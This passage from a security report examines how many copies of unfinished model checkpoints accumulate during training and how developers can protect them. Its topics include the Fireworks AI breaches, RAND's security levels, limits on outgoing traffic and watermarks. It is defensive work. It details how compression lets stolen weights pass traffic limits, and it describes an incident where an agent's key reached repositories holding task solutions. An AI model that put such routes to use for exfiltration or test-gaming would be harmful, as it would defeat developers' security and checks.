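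The K2 Team also ran a scheduled job that copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud, to guard against losing the cluster's own storage. Most developers of large models probably take a similar precaution. These backups mean that anything worth keeping exists in at least two places, which may have different administrators and passwords.

### Complete copies and shards

The number of files is much larger than the number of models a thief could take. Suppose a model like K2-Horizon's 375B trains on 2,048 chips and each chip writes its own shard. Each save would then produce 2,048 files that together make up one copy of the model, so 101 milestones would produce more than 200,000 files but only 101 copies.

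The number of complete copies of the model in the chips' memory depends on how the work is divided. In the simplest form of data parallelism, every worker holds the whole model and processes a different part of the batch. The K2 Team instead split everything across its servers. With 2,048 chips in 256 servers, each server would permanently hold only about 18 GB of the 4.55 TB of weights and optimiser state.

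No one could run the model from the share of the weights that one server stores, but all of the weights pass through every server during each training step. To do its part of the step, a server temporarily gathers the full weights of one layer, uses them and discards those that belong to other servers. It repeats this for every layer.

The number of copies in memory can also change during a run. When the K2 Team extended the 375B model's texts to 512,000 tokens, a single text became too long for one group of chips, and they divided each text among four groups. Each group needed its own complete copy of the weights, so the cluster's memory held four copies instead of one, although a save still produced only one checkpoint.

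Some developers keep extra copies in memory because reading a checkpoint from disk is slow. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models describes redundant copies of the model state in the memory of the training machines. After a failure, the run could recover from an intact copy without loading a checkpoint. Google's largest run spent 97% of its time on useful training, up from 85% for earlier models, despite using a larger cluster.

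Copies in memory vanish when the machines lose power, and each is normally spread over many machines. So they matter less to a defender than checkpoints in storage, where all the shards are in one folder and one permission usually gives access to all of them. A checkpoint may pass through ordinary memory, a server's own disk, the cluster's shared storage and a cloud service on its way from the chips to a long-term archive. Generally, only the shared storage and the cloud service hold the whole model in one place.

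### Copies for testing and side projects

Developers test a model throughout training, usually on other machines. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how, for each training step the team wanted to evaluate, Cursor's software reserved a deployment, moved chips to it and sent the weights there from the training cluster, which was often in another region. The tests used the same software as Cursor's customers, so that the scores would reflect what customers would experience. A test like this needs a complete, working model, so someone must first join the shards or load them together.

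Testing also creates copies in new formats. The K2 Team used its own software, xLLM, for pretraining and mid-training, Megatron-LM for reinforcement learning, and SGLang to run the model. Each program arranges the weights differently, so moving the model between them requires converting the weights. The institute later published 23 compressed versions of its six models. Such files are easier to use than the original checkpoint because they don't depend on the layout of the training cluster.

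Teams also take checkpoints from the main run to start other work early. To make Composer 2 produce text faster, Cursor added small layers that predict several tokens ahead, because the main model can check those predictions more quickly than it can write each token itself. The team trained these layers on top of a checkpoint from the middle of continued pretraining, then joined them to the main model for the last two phases.

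The extra layers in that side project learned to match the probabilities that the main model gave to every possible next token, so the whole main model had to run throughout. A project that produces only a few small layers can therefore need a complete copy of an unfinished model, possibly on machines that another team manages.

Post-training adds to the number of versions, as K2-Horizon's smaller models show. The team trained the 0.9B model on mathematics, code, mathematics again and code again, each time starting from the previous result. They then trained two specialists from the last result, merged them and trained the merged model further. This produces at least eight distinct models, even if the team keeps only the last checkpoint of each stage. A 0.9B model is tiny by current standards, but a developer could follow the same sequence with a large one.

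### Several sites and a stream of new weights

Training at more than one site adds complete copies. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in several data centres at once. It split the model across the chips within each large group and divided the data between the groups, so every group needed a full set of weights and every site had at least one. Splitting a single copy between distant sites would avoid this, but the chips would have to exchange intermediate results over long distances for every layer.

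In reinforcement learning, the model also has to run on many machines that generate its attempts at tasks. A server in the training cluster permanently holds only a small share of the model, but a server that runs the model can hold all of it. At 4 bits per weight, a version of the 375B model fits on two of a server's eight chips. A hundred of these servers may therefore hold between one hundred and several hundred complete copies.

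These machines also need frequent updates, because the model learns best from attempts that its current version has made. For K2-Horizon, a separate group of machines produced the attempts and received new weights after every update. The K2 Team trained five specialised copies of the 375B model this way. They list as an advantage that different teams can train the specialists on different clusters, though doing so also puts copies of the model in more places.

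Some tasks last so long that the weights change before the model has finished. If the machines waited for the slowest attempt before each update, most would sit idle. The K2 Team's system therefore interrupted an attempt between two calls to the model, loaded the new weights and continued from the same point. It discarded any attempt that included text from a version more than five updates old. Composer 2's machines could also change weights in the middle of an attempt. In both cases the new version replaced the old one in memory, so the number of copies stayed the same, but a machine could hold many versions, one after another, during a run.

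Cursor sent the weights through a shared folder in Amazon's cloud storage. After each training step, the training machines uploaded only the differences from the previous version. For a model with 1.04 trillion weights, the differences came to a few gigabytes, compared with about 2.1 TB for the full weights at 2 bytes each. Clusters in the United States and Europe then downloaded the differences, and each reconstructed the current model.

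A set of differences is useless without the version it applies to, but a chain of them and one complete version are enough to reconstruct every model the run produced along the way. If each set took up 5 GB, the differences from 400 steps would represent 400 versions in no more space than one complete copy, and someone who counted only full-size files would miss nearly all of them.

Some checkpoints in reinforcement learning do not contain the model. Cursor also saved the state of the simulated workplaces and batches of completed attempts, so that a crash would not erase them. An outsider might learn something about the tasks and scoring from these files, but could not run the model with them. An inventory that searches file names for "checkpoint" could therefore count files that hold no copy of the model and miss copies stored under other names.

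A defender also has to consider the simulated workplaces. The K2 Team gave its agents a GitHub key so that they could download more code. Because of an oversight, the key at first also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. *K2-Horizon* mentions no exposure of weights, but the mistake shows how easily a system built for one purpose can reach private material elsewhere.

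### The Fireworks AI breaches

The machines that run a model during reinforcement learning may belong to another company. Cursor, for example, used Fireworks AI for Composer 2. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and suffered two intrusions in October 2026.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder reached evaluation job settings where customers had stored keys and other secrets. The company initially found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data.

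The other intrusion began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, dates the attack on the provider to 23 October. The next day, the attackers used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program of their own, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg this breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

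On 9 November, Fireworks reported that further investigation had found that intruders also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal and David's summary both attribute this to the early-October intrusion. Greig's article is less clear because it mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" just after describing the later intrusion. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, gives a single list of exposed data for both intrusions. The incomplete models were more likely exposed in the early-October intrusion, but the public reports are not conclusive.

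They also leave unclear what "incomplete" means. It could refer to checkpoints from unfinished training jobs, which a thief might be able to run and train further, or to partial sets of files, which might be useless. 杨 used a Chinese word that means "unfinished", but this may only reflect the translation.

No frontier developer's model is known to be involved. The customers in David's account are Uber, Notion and Cursor, and none reported a stolen model. Cursor reported that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a storage folder with records of coding agents' work. Some of these records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered version of a programming tool in Cursor's extension marketplace. The accounts contain no report that the intruders reached Composer's weights.

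Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that makes money by selling stolen access to language models, so the intruders may not have been looking for models. Someone who steals keys for that purpose can still come across checkpoints within reach. Developers may therefore underestimate how many people could end up with an unfinished model if they assume that only a rival or a government would want one.

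Fireworks also took more than a month after the discovery on 6 October to announce that models were affected. Investigating an intrusion is slow, and early findings are often incomplete. A company that doesn't already know which systems contain its checkpoints also has to find that out during the investigation.

### Counting the copies

A simple inventory multiplies four numbers for each kind of copy:

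complete copies = runs × checkpoints kept per run × copies per location × locations

The example below applies this to a model the size of K2-Horizon's 375B while reinforcement learning is under way. It uses the K2 Team's interval for milestones and its five specialists. The other numbers are assumptions:

- The developer stores milestones and specialists' checkpoints both on the cluster and in the cloud.
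- Each specialist's run keeps 20 checkpoints.
- Ten side projects each keep two full-size checkpoints.
- The evaluation team keeps 12 checkpoints in two formats.
- Each specialist runs on 16 servers at each of two sites, with one copy per server.

| Kind of copy | Runs | Checkpoints kept per run | Copies per location | Locations | Complete copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones of the main run | 1 | 101 | 1 | 2 | 202 |
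| Specialists' checkpoints | 5 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Side projects | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Evaluation copies | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Servers that run the specialists | 5 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 160 |
| Total | | | | | 606 |

The table counts a full set of shards in storage as one copy. It leaves out the weights spread across the memory of the training clusters, recent checkpoints that the software will soon delete, and small trial models. It also treats a cloud service as one location, even though such services keep redundant data internally.

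Halfway through pretraining, the same developer would have had about 110 copies, with 45 milestones stored at two locations each and perhaps 20 recent checkpoints on the cluster. By the end of the run, the total would have grown to about 600. About 60% of those come from post-training, when a checkpoint needs the least further work and is therefore most useful to a thief with little computing power.

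The result depends heavily on the number of servers that run the model. If each specialist ran on 1,000 servers instead of 32, the servers alone would hold 5,000 copies. Doubling the number of side projects would add only 20. A developer who wants a better estimate should therefore count the servers first. Most of the copies on them are duplicates, though, because the servers run only the current version of each specialist.

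More copies do not raise the risk in proportion. The 101 milestones in the cloud may all be behind one password, and anyone who has it can take one or all of them. The extra checkpoints let a thief choose the best or average several, but they hardly affect the chance that someone gets in. For that, it is more useful to count separate systems. If each of k systems has an independent chance p of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is:

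1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that p is 1%. Midway through pretraining, when the checkpoints are only on the cluster and in the cloud, the chance is about 2%. If side projects, evaluation and the two sites that run the specialists add four more systems, it rises to almost 6%. Both figures are invented, and some systems are much better protected than others. Still, storing checkpoints in a new location raises the risk more than adding another checkpoint to a location that already has a hundred.

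Assuming independence is also optimistic, because credentials stored in one system often give access to another. Uber had built its own cloud environment for its work with Fireworks. David recounts that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read data there without setting off Uber's alerts. An inventory of checkpoints therefore has to include each location and the accounts and outside companies that can access it.

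## Reducing and protecting the copies

### Listing and ranking the checkpoints

A researcher may copy a checkpoint to another server for a few days' work and then forget about it. In its guidance on securing weights, RAND asks developers either to make such copies technically impossible or to search the company network for them regularly. According to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly urges organisations in draft guidance to list their models, access keys and datasets, and to map how data moves between systems.

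The list should record each copy's training step, file format, location and deletion date, which key encrypts it, and everyone who can access it, including outside companies. The training software has most of this information whenever it saves a checkpoint, so it can add entries automatically, which takes researchers almost no time. If the tools for copying and converting checkpoints also add entries, the list will include most of the copies people make by hand.

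The developer can then rank the copies by their remaining cost to a thief.

| Protection | Checkpoints | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Finished models, checkpoints from post-training, the newest base model | A thief can use them at once or after a few weeks of training |
| Strict | Late pretraining and mid-training | They hold most of the final model's knowledge, and a well-equipped rival could finish them |
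| Standard | Early pretraining | Few thieves could finish them before free models catch up |
| Separate | Small trial models and their results | They are nearly worthless as products but reveal the recipe |

A compressed or converted copy belongs in the same group as the original, since it can do nearly everything the original can. Checkpoints should move to a more protected group as soon as training reaches a new kind of data, such as agent records. They can move to a less protected group once open-weight models match what a thief could build from the checkpoints, unless the developer still plans to build a new product on them. Even early checkpoints need real protection, because a rival with more computing power than the developer gains the most from stealing early.

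### RAND's five levels

RAND describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each would probably stop attackers of a certain strength, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. The table shows their measures for copies of the weights.

| Level | Attackers | Main requirements for copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption with keys of at least 128 bits; a log of who opens the weights |
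| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; 256-bit encryption; a key management system; regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central locations; approval from several people for every new copy; at most 20 people able to make one |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption in use, where available |
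| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights; no way to recover a lost key |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed more about the higher levels, where the measures interfere with research. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

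Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. Thiergart added that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids. The estimate was informal and is now eighteen months old.

RAND's 2026 report on training methods builds on these levels. At the third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add secure deletion and formal compartments, which limit each employee to part of the company's secrets. At the fourth, they add copies that expire or destroy themselves, and rules that at least two people must be present for the most sensitive access. They designed these measures to protect training methods, but developers could use most of them for checkpoints too. The measures are particularly relevant to small trial models, because the 2024 report concentrates on research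 with large trained models and leaves out research on smaller ones.

### Keeping fewer checkpoints

The developer from the earlier inventory, with about 600 complete copies, could keep only the ten newest milestones of the main run, every tenth older one, and the last checkpoint of each stage. That would leave about 24 of the 101 milestones. If each specialist's run also kept 3 checkpoints instead of 20, the total would fall to about 280.

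The chance of theft hardly changes, however, because the remaining copies are in the same places. Deletion helps more when it removes every copy from a system. If the evaluation team and the side projects delete their copies as soon as they finish, four systems hold copies for much of the run instead of six. With the 1% annual risk per system assumed earlier, this lowers the chance of a breach from 5.9% to 3.9%.

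Deleting every trace of a checkpoint is difficult, since cloud services and backups may keep duplicates. Encryption offers a way round this:

1. The training software encrypts each checkpoint with its own random key, usually 256 bits long.
2. A key management system stores the keys away from the checkpoints and releases them only to authorised people and software.
3. To delete a checkpoint, the system destroys its key.

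Erasing the encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including forgotten ones. The developer has to reliably erase 32 bytes instead of 4.55 TB in several places. A thief who copied the encrypted file months earlier, without the key, can no longer decrypt it by stealing the key later.

Destroying a checkpoint's encryption key does not protect it if someone has an unencrypted copy or a copy encrypted under another key. For example, when an evaluation team converts a checkpoint to a different format, it creates new files that stay readable after the original key is gone. The inventory has to link each converted copy to its original so that the developer can destroy all the related keys.

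Researchers have good reasons to object to deletion. Fixing a problem discovered late can require an old checkpoint, as when the K2 Team rolled its 7B model back 22,124 steps. Anyone who wants to reproduce an experiment needs the checkpoint it started from. An auditor could repeat the training between two saved checkpoints and compare the results to confirm that a developer trained a model as declared. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can prove that a checkpoint hasn't changed since a certain date, but the auditor would still need the checkpoint itself.

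Engineers can also use old checkpoints to find when an unwanted behaviour appeared. Suppose a finished model writes sabotaged code in certain situations. Engineers can test a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then one from the middle of the half in which the behaviour began, and so on. With 101 milestones, seven tests narrow the origin to a stretch of 5,000 steps, or 168 billion tokens, if the behaviour persisted once it appeared.

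The engineers would then want to know what data the model was trained on during those steps. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), calls for records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. If only every tenth milestone remains, the engineers can narrow the search only to a stretch of 50,000 steps, and they may have to repeat up to a tenth of the run to narrow it further.

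An offline archive preserves most of these benefits. Older milestone checkpoints go into storage without a network connection, and two people have to agree before anyone can read one. Researchers might wait a day for a checkpoint, but their questions about old ones are seldom urgent. Recent checkpoints stay on the cluster because the training run may need them within minutes.

Destroying keys also conflicts with the need for backups. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that NIST's draft guidance calls for protected and regularly tested backups of critical AI assets. RAND's SL5, by contrast, allows no way to recover a lost key. If each checkpoint has its own key, a developer who loses the newest one loses only the work since the previous save. But many systems encrypt all these keys with one master key,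 and a developer who loses that could lose the whole run. Below SL5, a developer can keep a spare master key that several people have to unlock together.

### Who can reach the weights

From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few central locations, such as one each for training, research and serving customers. Every further copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Developers cannot apply this rule literally to a training run, because the software may save thousands of checkpoints. They can instead approve in advance all automatic saving to one location, and require individual approval for copies that leave it. The training software then needs permission to write new checkpoints and read recent ones, but not to send them anywhere else.

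Researchers can do a lot without a copy of their own. RAND suggests three arrangements:

- **Fixed functions:** researchers send in data and receive results through functions that the security team has checked. For fine-tuning, one function runs the model forwards and another passes gradients back, and neither returns the weights.
- **Free code with limited output:** researchers run any program they like next to the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave the server, such as 1% of the weights' size per year.
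- **An isolated room:** researchers have full access on computers without outside connections, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

RAND would allow at most 100 people to have access with limited output, and at most 50 to have access to the isolated room. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

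Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, would probably suffer most. Popular interpretability and debugging tools read the full weights, so researchers would have to rebuild them or work in the isolated room. SL3 also keeps outside services away from the weights, which would rule out an arrangement like Cursor's with Fireworks AI.

At SL4, RAND also calls for at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the software that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to spot a malicious change. If a fault in that software stopped a run, waiting a day to approve the fix would waste about $98,000 on the 2,048-chip cluster from the earlier example. Developers can make such stoppages rare by keeping the access software small and separate from the training code, which researchers change far more often.

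Thiergart warned that the strict compartments common in secret government work would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and productivity to be worse for methods than for weights, so a developer could have strict rules for checkpoints and still let researchers discuss their work fairly freely.

Decoys are a much cheaper measure. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses and setting off an alarm if anyone opens it. Many experts doubt that decoys work, but decoys may suit training storage better than most systems, because one more old checkpoint among hundreds would not look out of place.

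### Encryption during training

Ordinary encryption protects weights on disks and networks, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing also protects them during the calculation. A sealed part of the processor creates the key, decrypts the weights internally and runs only programs that were checked and signed beforehand. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as the next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against physical tampering.

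Much of the design work concerns inference. The sealed program RAND describes outputs only the model's answers, and a white paper that the security company Irregular published with Anthropic is also about inference.

Training is harder to protect this way. Thousands of chips exchange gradients and pieces of the weights, so every chip and every link between them needs protection. The program also has to output complete checkpoints, which it must encrypt before they leave the sealed area. And researchers often change their training code, so someone would have to check and sign it again each time.

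For SL5, RAND proposes sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but can never output its weights. It leaves open how these devices would synchronise weights during training, and expects training to happen on an isolated network instead.

### Separating weights, optimiser state and data

A developer can also store the parts of a resumable checkpoint separately, encrypted with different keys. Hiding the optimiser state adds little security, because a thief can use the weights without it. But its files reveal some training settings, so it makes sense to keep those files from people who only need to run the model.

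Separating the weights from the late-stage data is more worthwhile. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a similar separation for sensitive research data, with a computing job bringing the pieces together only when needed.

The drawback is that a run can recover from a failure only if the software can reach every store and every key. Failures are so frequent that requiring two people to approve each restart would often leave thousands of chips idle. The key management system therefore has to release keys to the training software automatically, and the developer can reserve human approval for other requests.

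### Limits on outgoing traffic

Weights are far larger than most other data that has to leave a data centre, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting outgoing traffic. For SL4, RAND suggests using hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to limit outgoing data to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For K2-Horizon's 375B model, that is 38 GB a year, or 3.2 GB a month.

The limit has to allow for compression. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs to move only a tenth of the model's normal size, or even less. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to about a fourteenth of its normal size. After some further training, the compressed model scored 54.9 on MMLU, compared with 56.5 for the original. Their results suggest that larger models may compress even better.

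A tenth of the 375B model is 76 GB, which would take about two years to steal at 3.2 GB a month. By then, open-weight models would probably have overtaken the stolen one, since the longest lead in the earlier example was nine months. The developer could allow up to 8.4 GB a month (76/9) and the theft would still take nine months. This reasoning applies to commercial rivals, but a thief who wants a model for cyberattacks might still find it useful after two years.

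Slowing a theft also gives the defender more time to notice it. If the chance of detection is p each day, the chance that a thief remains undetected for T days is:

(1 − p)^T

If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a thief has a 48% chance of remaining undetected for two years. At 1% a day, the thief's chance is less than one in a thousand. Traffic limits therefore work best with good monitoring.

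At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network. That seems generous for a model of this size, because 76 GB could leave in less than seven weeks. This limit is better suited to models of many terabytes. RAND also wants several people to review anything that leaves. Its experts argued heatedly about traffic limits in general. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate work.

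Training makes such limits much harder to set. One resumable checkpoint of 4.55 TB would use up 120 years of the 38 GB annual allowance, yet the K2 Team routinely copied checkpoints to Amazon's cloud. Reinforcement learning at several sites causes the same problem. For a model the size of Composer 2, a yearly allowance of 5% of the weights is about 105 GB, which would last for 21 training steps if each update takes 5 GB.

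The developer can deal with this by drawing the boundary around the whole training site, including its storage and backups. The chips can then save terabytes at full speed, and only logs, test scores and messages have to leave the site. Large transfers of training data enter the site, so they don't need the limit placed on outgoing data. Guo and Tomlinson describe dedicated machines that handle large transfers in and out of AI data centres, and note that some high-security sites can limit the transfer rate at their gateways. The developer would have to give up ordinary cloud backups and build its own protected storage.

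If there are several sites, the boundary also has to include the connections between them. The *Security Architecture* chapter of a proposed standard for SL5 describes "weight enclaves", which separate the systems that need direct access to the weights, including training systems, from the rest of the research network.

One of the standard's *Open Questions* is whether long-distance connections can withstand attack by a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they can't, large amounts of data would have to travel on physical media. That might be acceptable for an occasional backup, but reinforcement learning needs new weights after almost every step. A developer that expects to need SL5 may therefore have to choose between the highest security and training at several sites.

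### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested defences that alter the model. They trained a small model on 100 million tokens with a penalty for rows of weights that vary together, because such rows are easier to compress. The compressed model took up only 3% to 10% more space than it would have without the penalty, which would add at most about ten weeks to a two-year theft.

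They also considered periodically rearranging the weights without changing the model's output, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder. The method would be awkward during training, because Adam keeps running averages for individual weights, and these would no longer match after a rearrangement.

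Their most promising defence was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made a copy. It cannot prevent a theft, but it can help to trace a stolen model to the system it came from. In a simple version, the developer picks R weights and gives each a secret sign s, either +1 or −1. To look for the mark, the developer adds up the weights with these signs:

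score = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_R w_R

In an unmarked model, the terms mostly cancel, and the score is typically around σ√R, where σ is the usual spread of the weights. To add the mark, the developer changes each weight by γ in the direction of its sign, which raises the score by γR. Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, so the score rises by 6σ√R, six times the usual random variation. With a million weights, each changes by only 0.6% of the spread.

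The watermark holds 128 bits, and adding it to one layer took 0.1 seconds. All 128 bits were still readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. The tests did not cover deliberate removal, and a thief who finishes training a stolen checkpoint would use far more tokens than the fine-tuning test did. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.6 million times as many.

Over such a long run, weight decay alone could greatly weaken the mark. At each step, AdamW normally shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. With the 375B model's pretraining settings, that is 0.00014 × 0.073, or about 0.001%. Training keeps rebuilding the useful part of the weights, but not the mark. Over the 57,000 steps of mid-training, the mark would keep about 56% of its original strength, or slightly more if the learning rate fell. A mark added halfway through pretraining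 would have less than a tenth of its strength left by the end. This calculation leaves out every other effect of training, but it suggests that watermarks are more reliable in late checkpoints than in early ones.

The developer also needs the suspect model's weights to check for such a mark, but a thief may let customers see only the model's answers. *WoE Wrote It? (2026)* describes a way to watermark a mixture-of-experts model so that the mark can be detected in the text it writes. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, a detector recognised 60% and 66% of the texts from two marked models, compared with 17% to 39% for older methods. The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of texts from unmarked models.

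Even a weakened mark can identify a model if the developer has enough text. If the detector flags 60% of texts from a marked model and 1% of texts from an unmarked one, it would almost always flag at least five of 20 texts from the marked model. It would flag that many from an unmarked model in about one of every 700,000 sets of 20, provided that the errors are independent.

Some marks also survive in a model's behaviour. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) studied marks that models pick up from training feedback. Marks in the way a model solved problems hardly changed over 1,024 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, while marks in the style of its answers faded more. Training designed to remove a mark reduced its effect to 1.8 percentage points, so a thief who knew about the mark could probably remove most of its effect.

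A developer with access to a suspect model's weights may not need a watermark. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compared models directly, looking for structure that two models would share only if they had a common ancestor. In tests on GPT-2 and other small networks, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model, even after fine-tuning, rounding or the removal of some weights. The method also classified ten public Llama 2 checkpoints correctly. It requires a copy of the original, which is another reason to keep some old checkpoints in the archive.

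Watermarks disrupt research very little if the developer adds them only to copies that leave the main storage, such as those for evaluation and side projects. The training run then continues with unmarked weights, and each copy can have its own mark.

### Whether current standards cover unfinished models

RAND's levels apply to unfinished models, since training is one of the five settings they are meant to protect. But the levels are voluntary, and RAND leaves out models whose weights are not critical to secure. Companies' safety policies often match security to the risk a model poses, which is hard to judge before the model is finished. RAND mentions the option of protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. That would suit checkpoints, because an early test can easily underestimate what a model will do after post-training.

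General security standards are less clear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. The gaps it lists include the need to define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. Guo and Tomlinson's draft calls for separate security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and AI models. A future standard would have to specify whether a half-trained checkpoint counts as intermediate data or a model, because the requirements for the two could differ considerably.

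Some of the most detailed security designs protect models only after training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), for example, presents a plan for SL5 sites that developers could build with existing technology to run trained models. A developer could protect its finished model this way and still leave nearly identical checkpoints on an ordinary training cluster. RAND's 2024 report warns that a thief can still get the weights from a less secure copy elsewhere, however good the rest of the security is.
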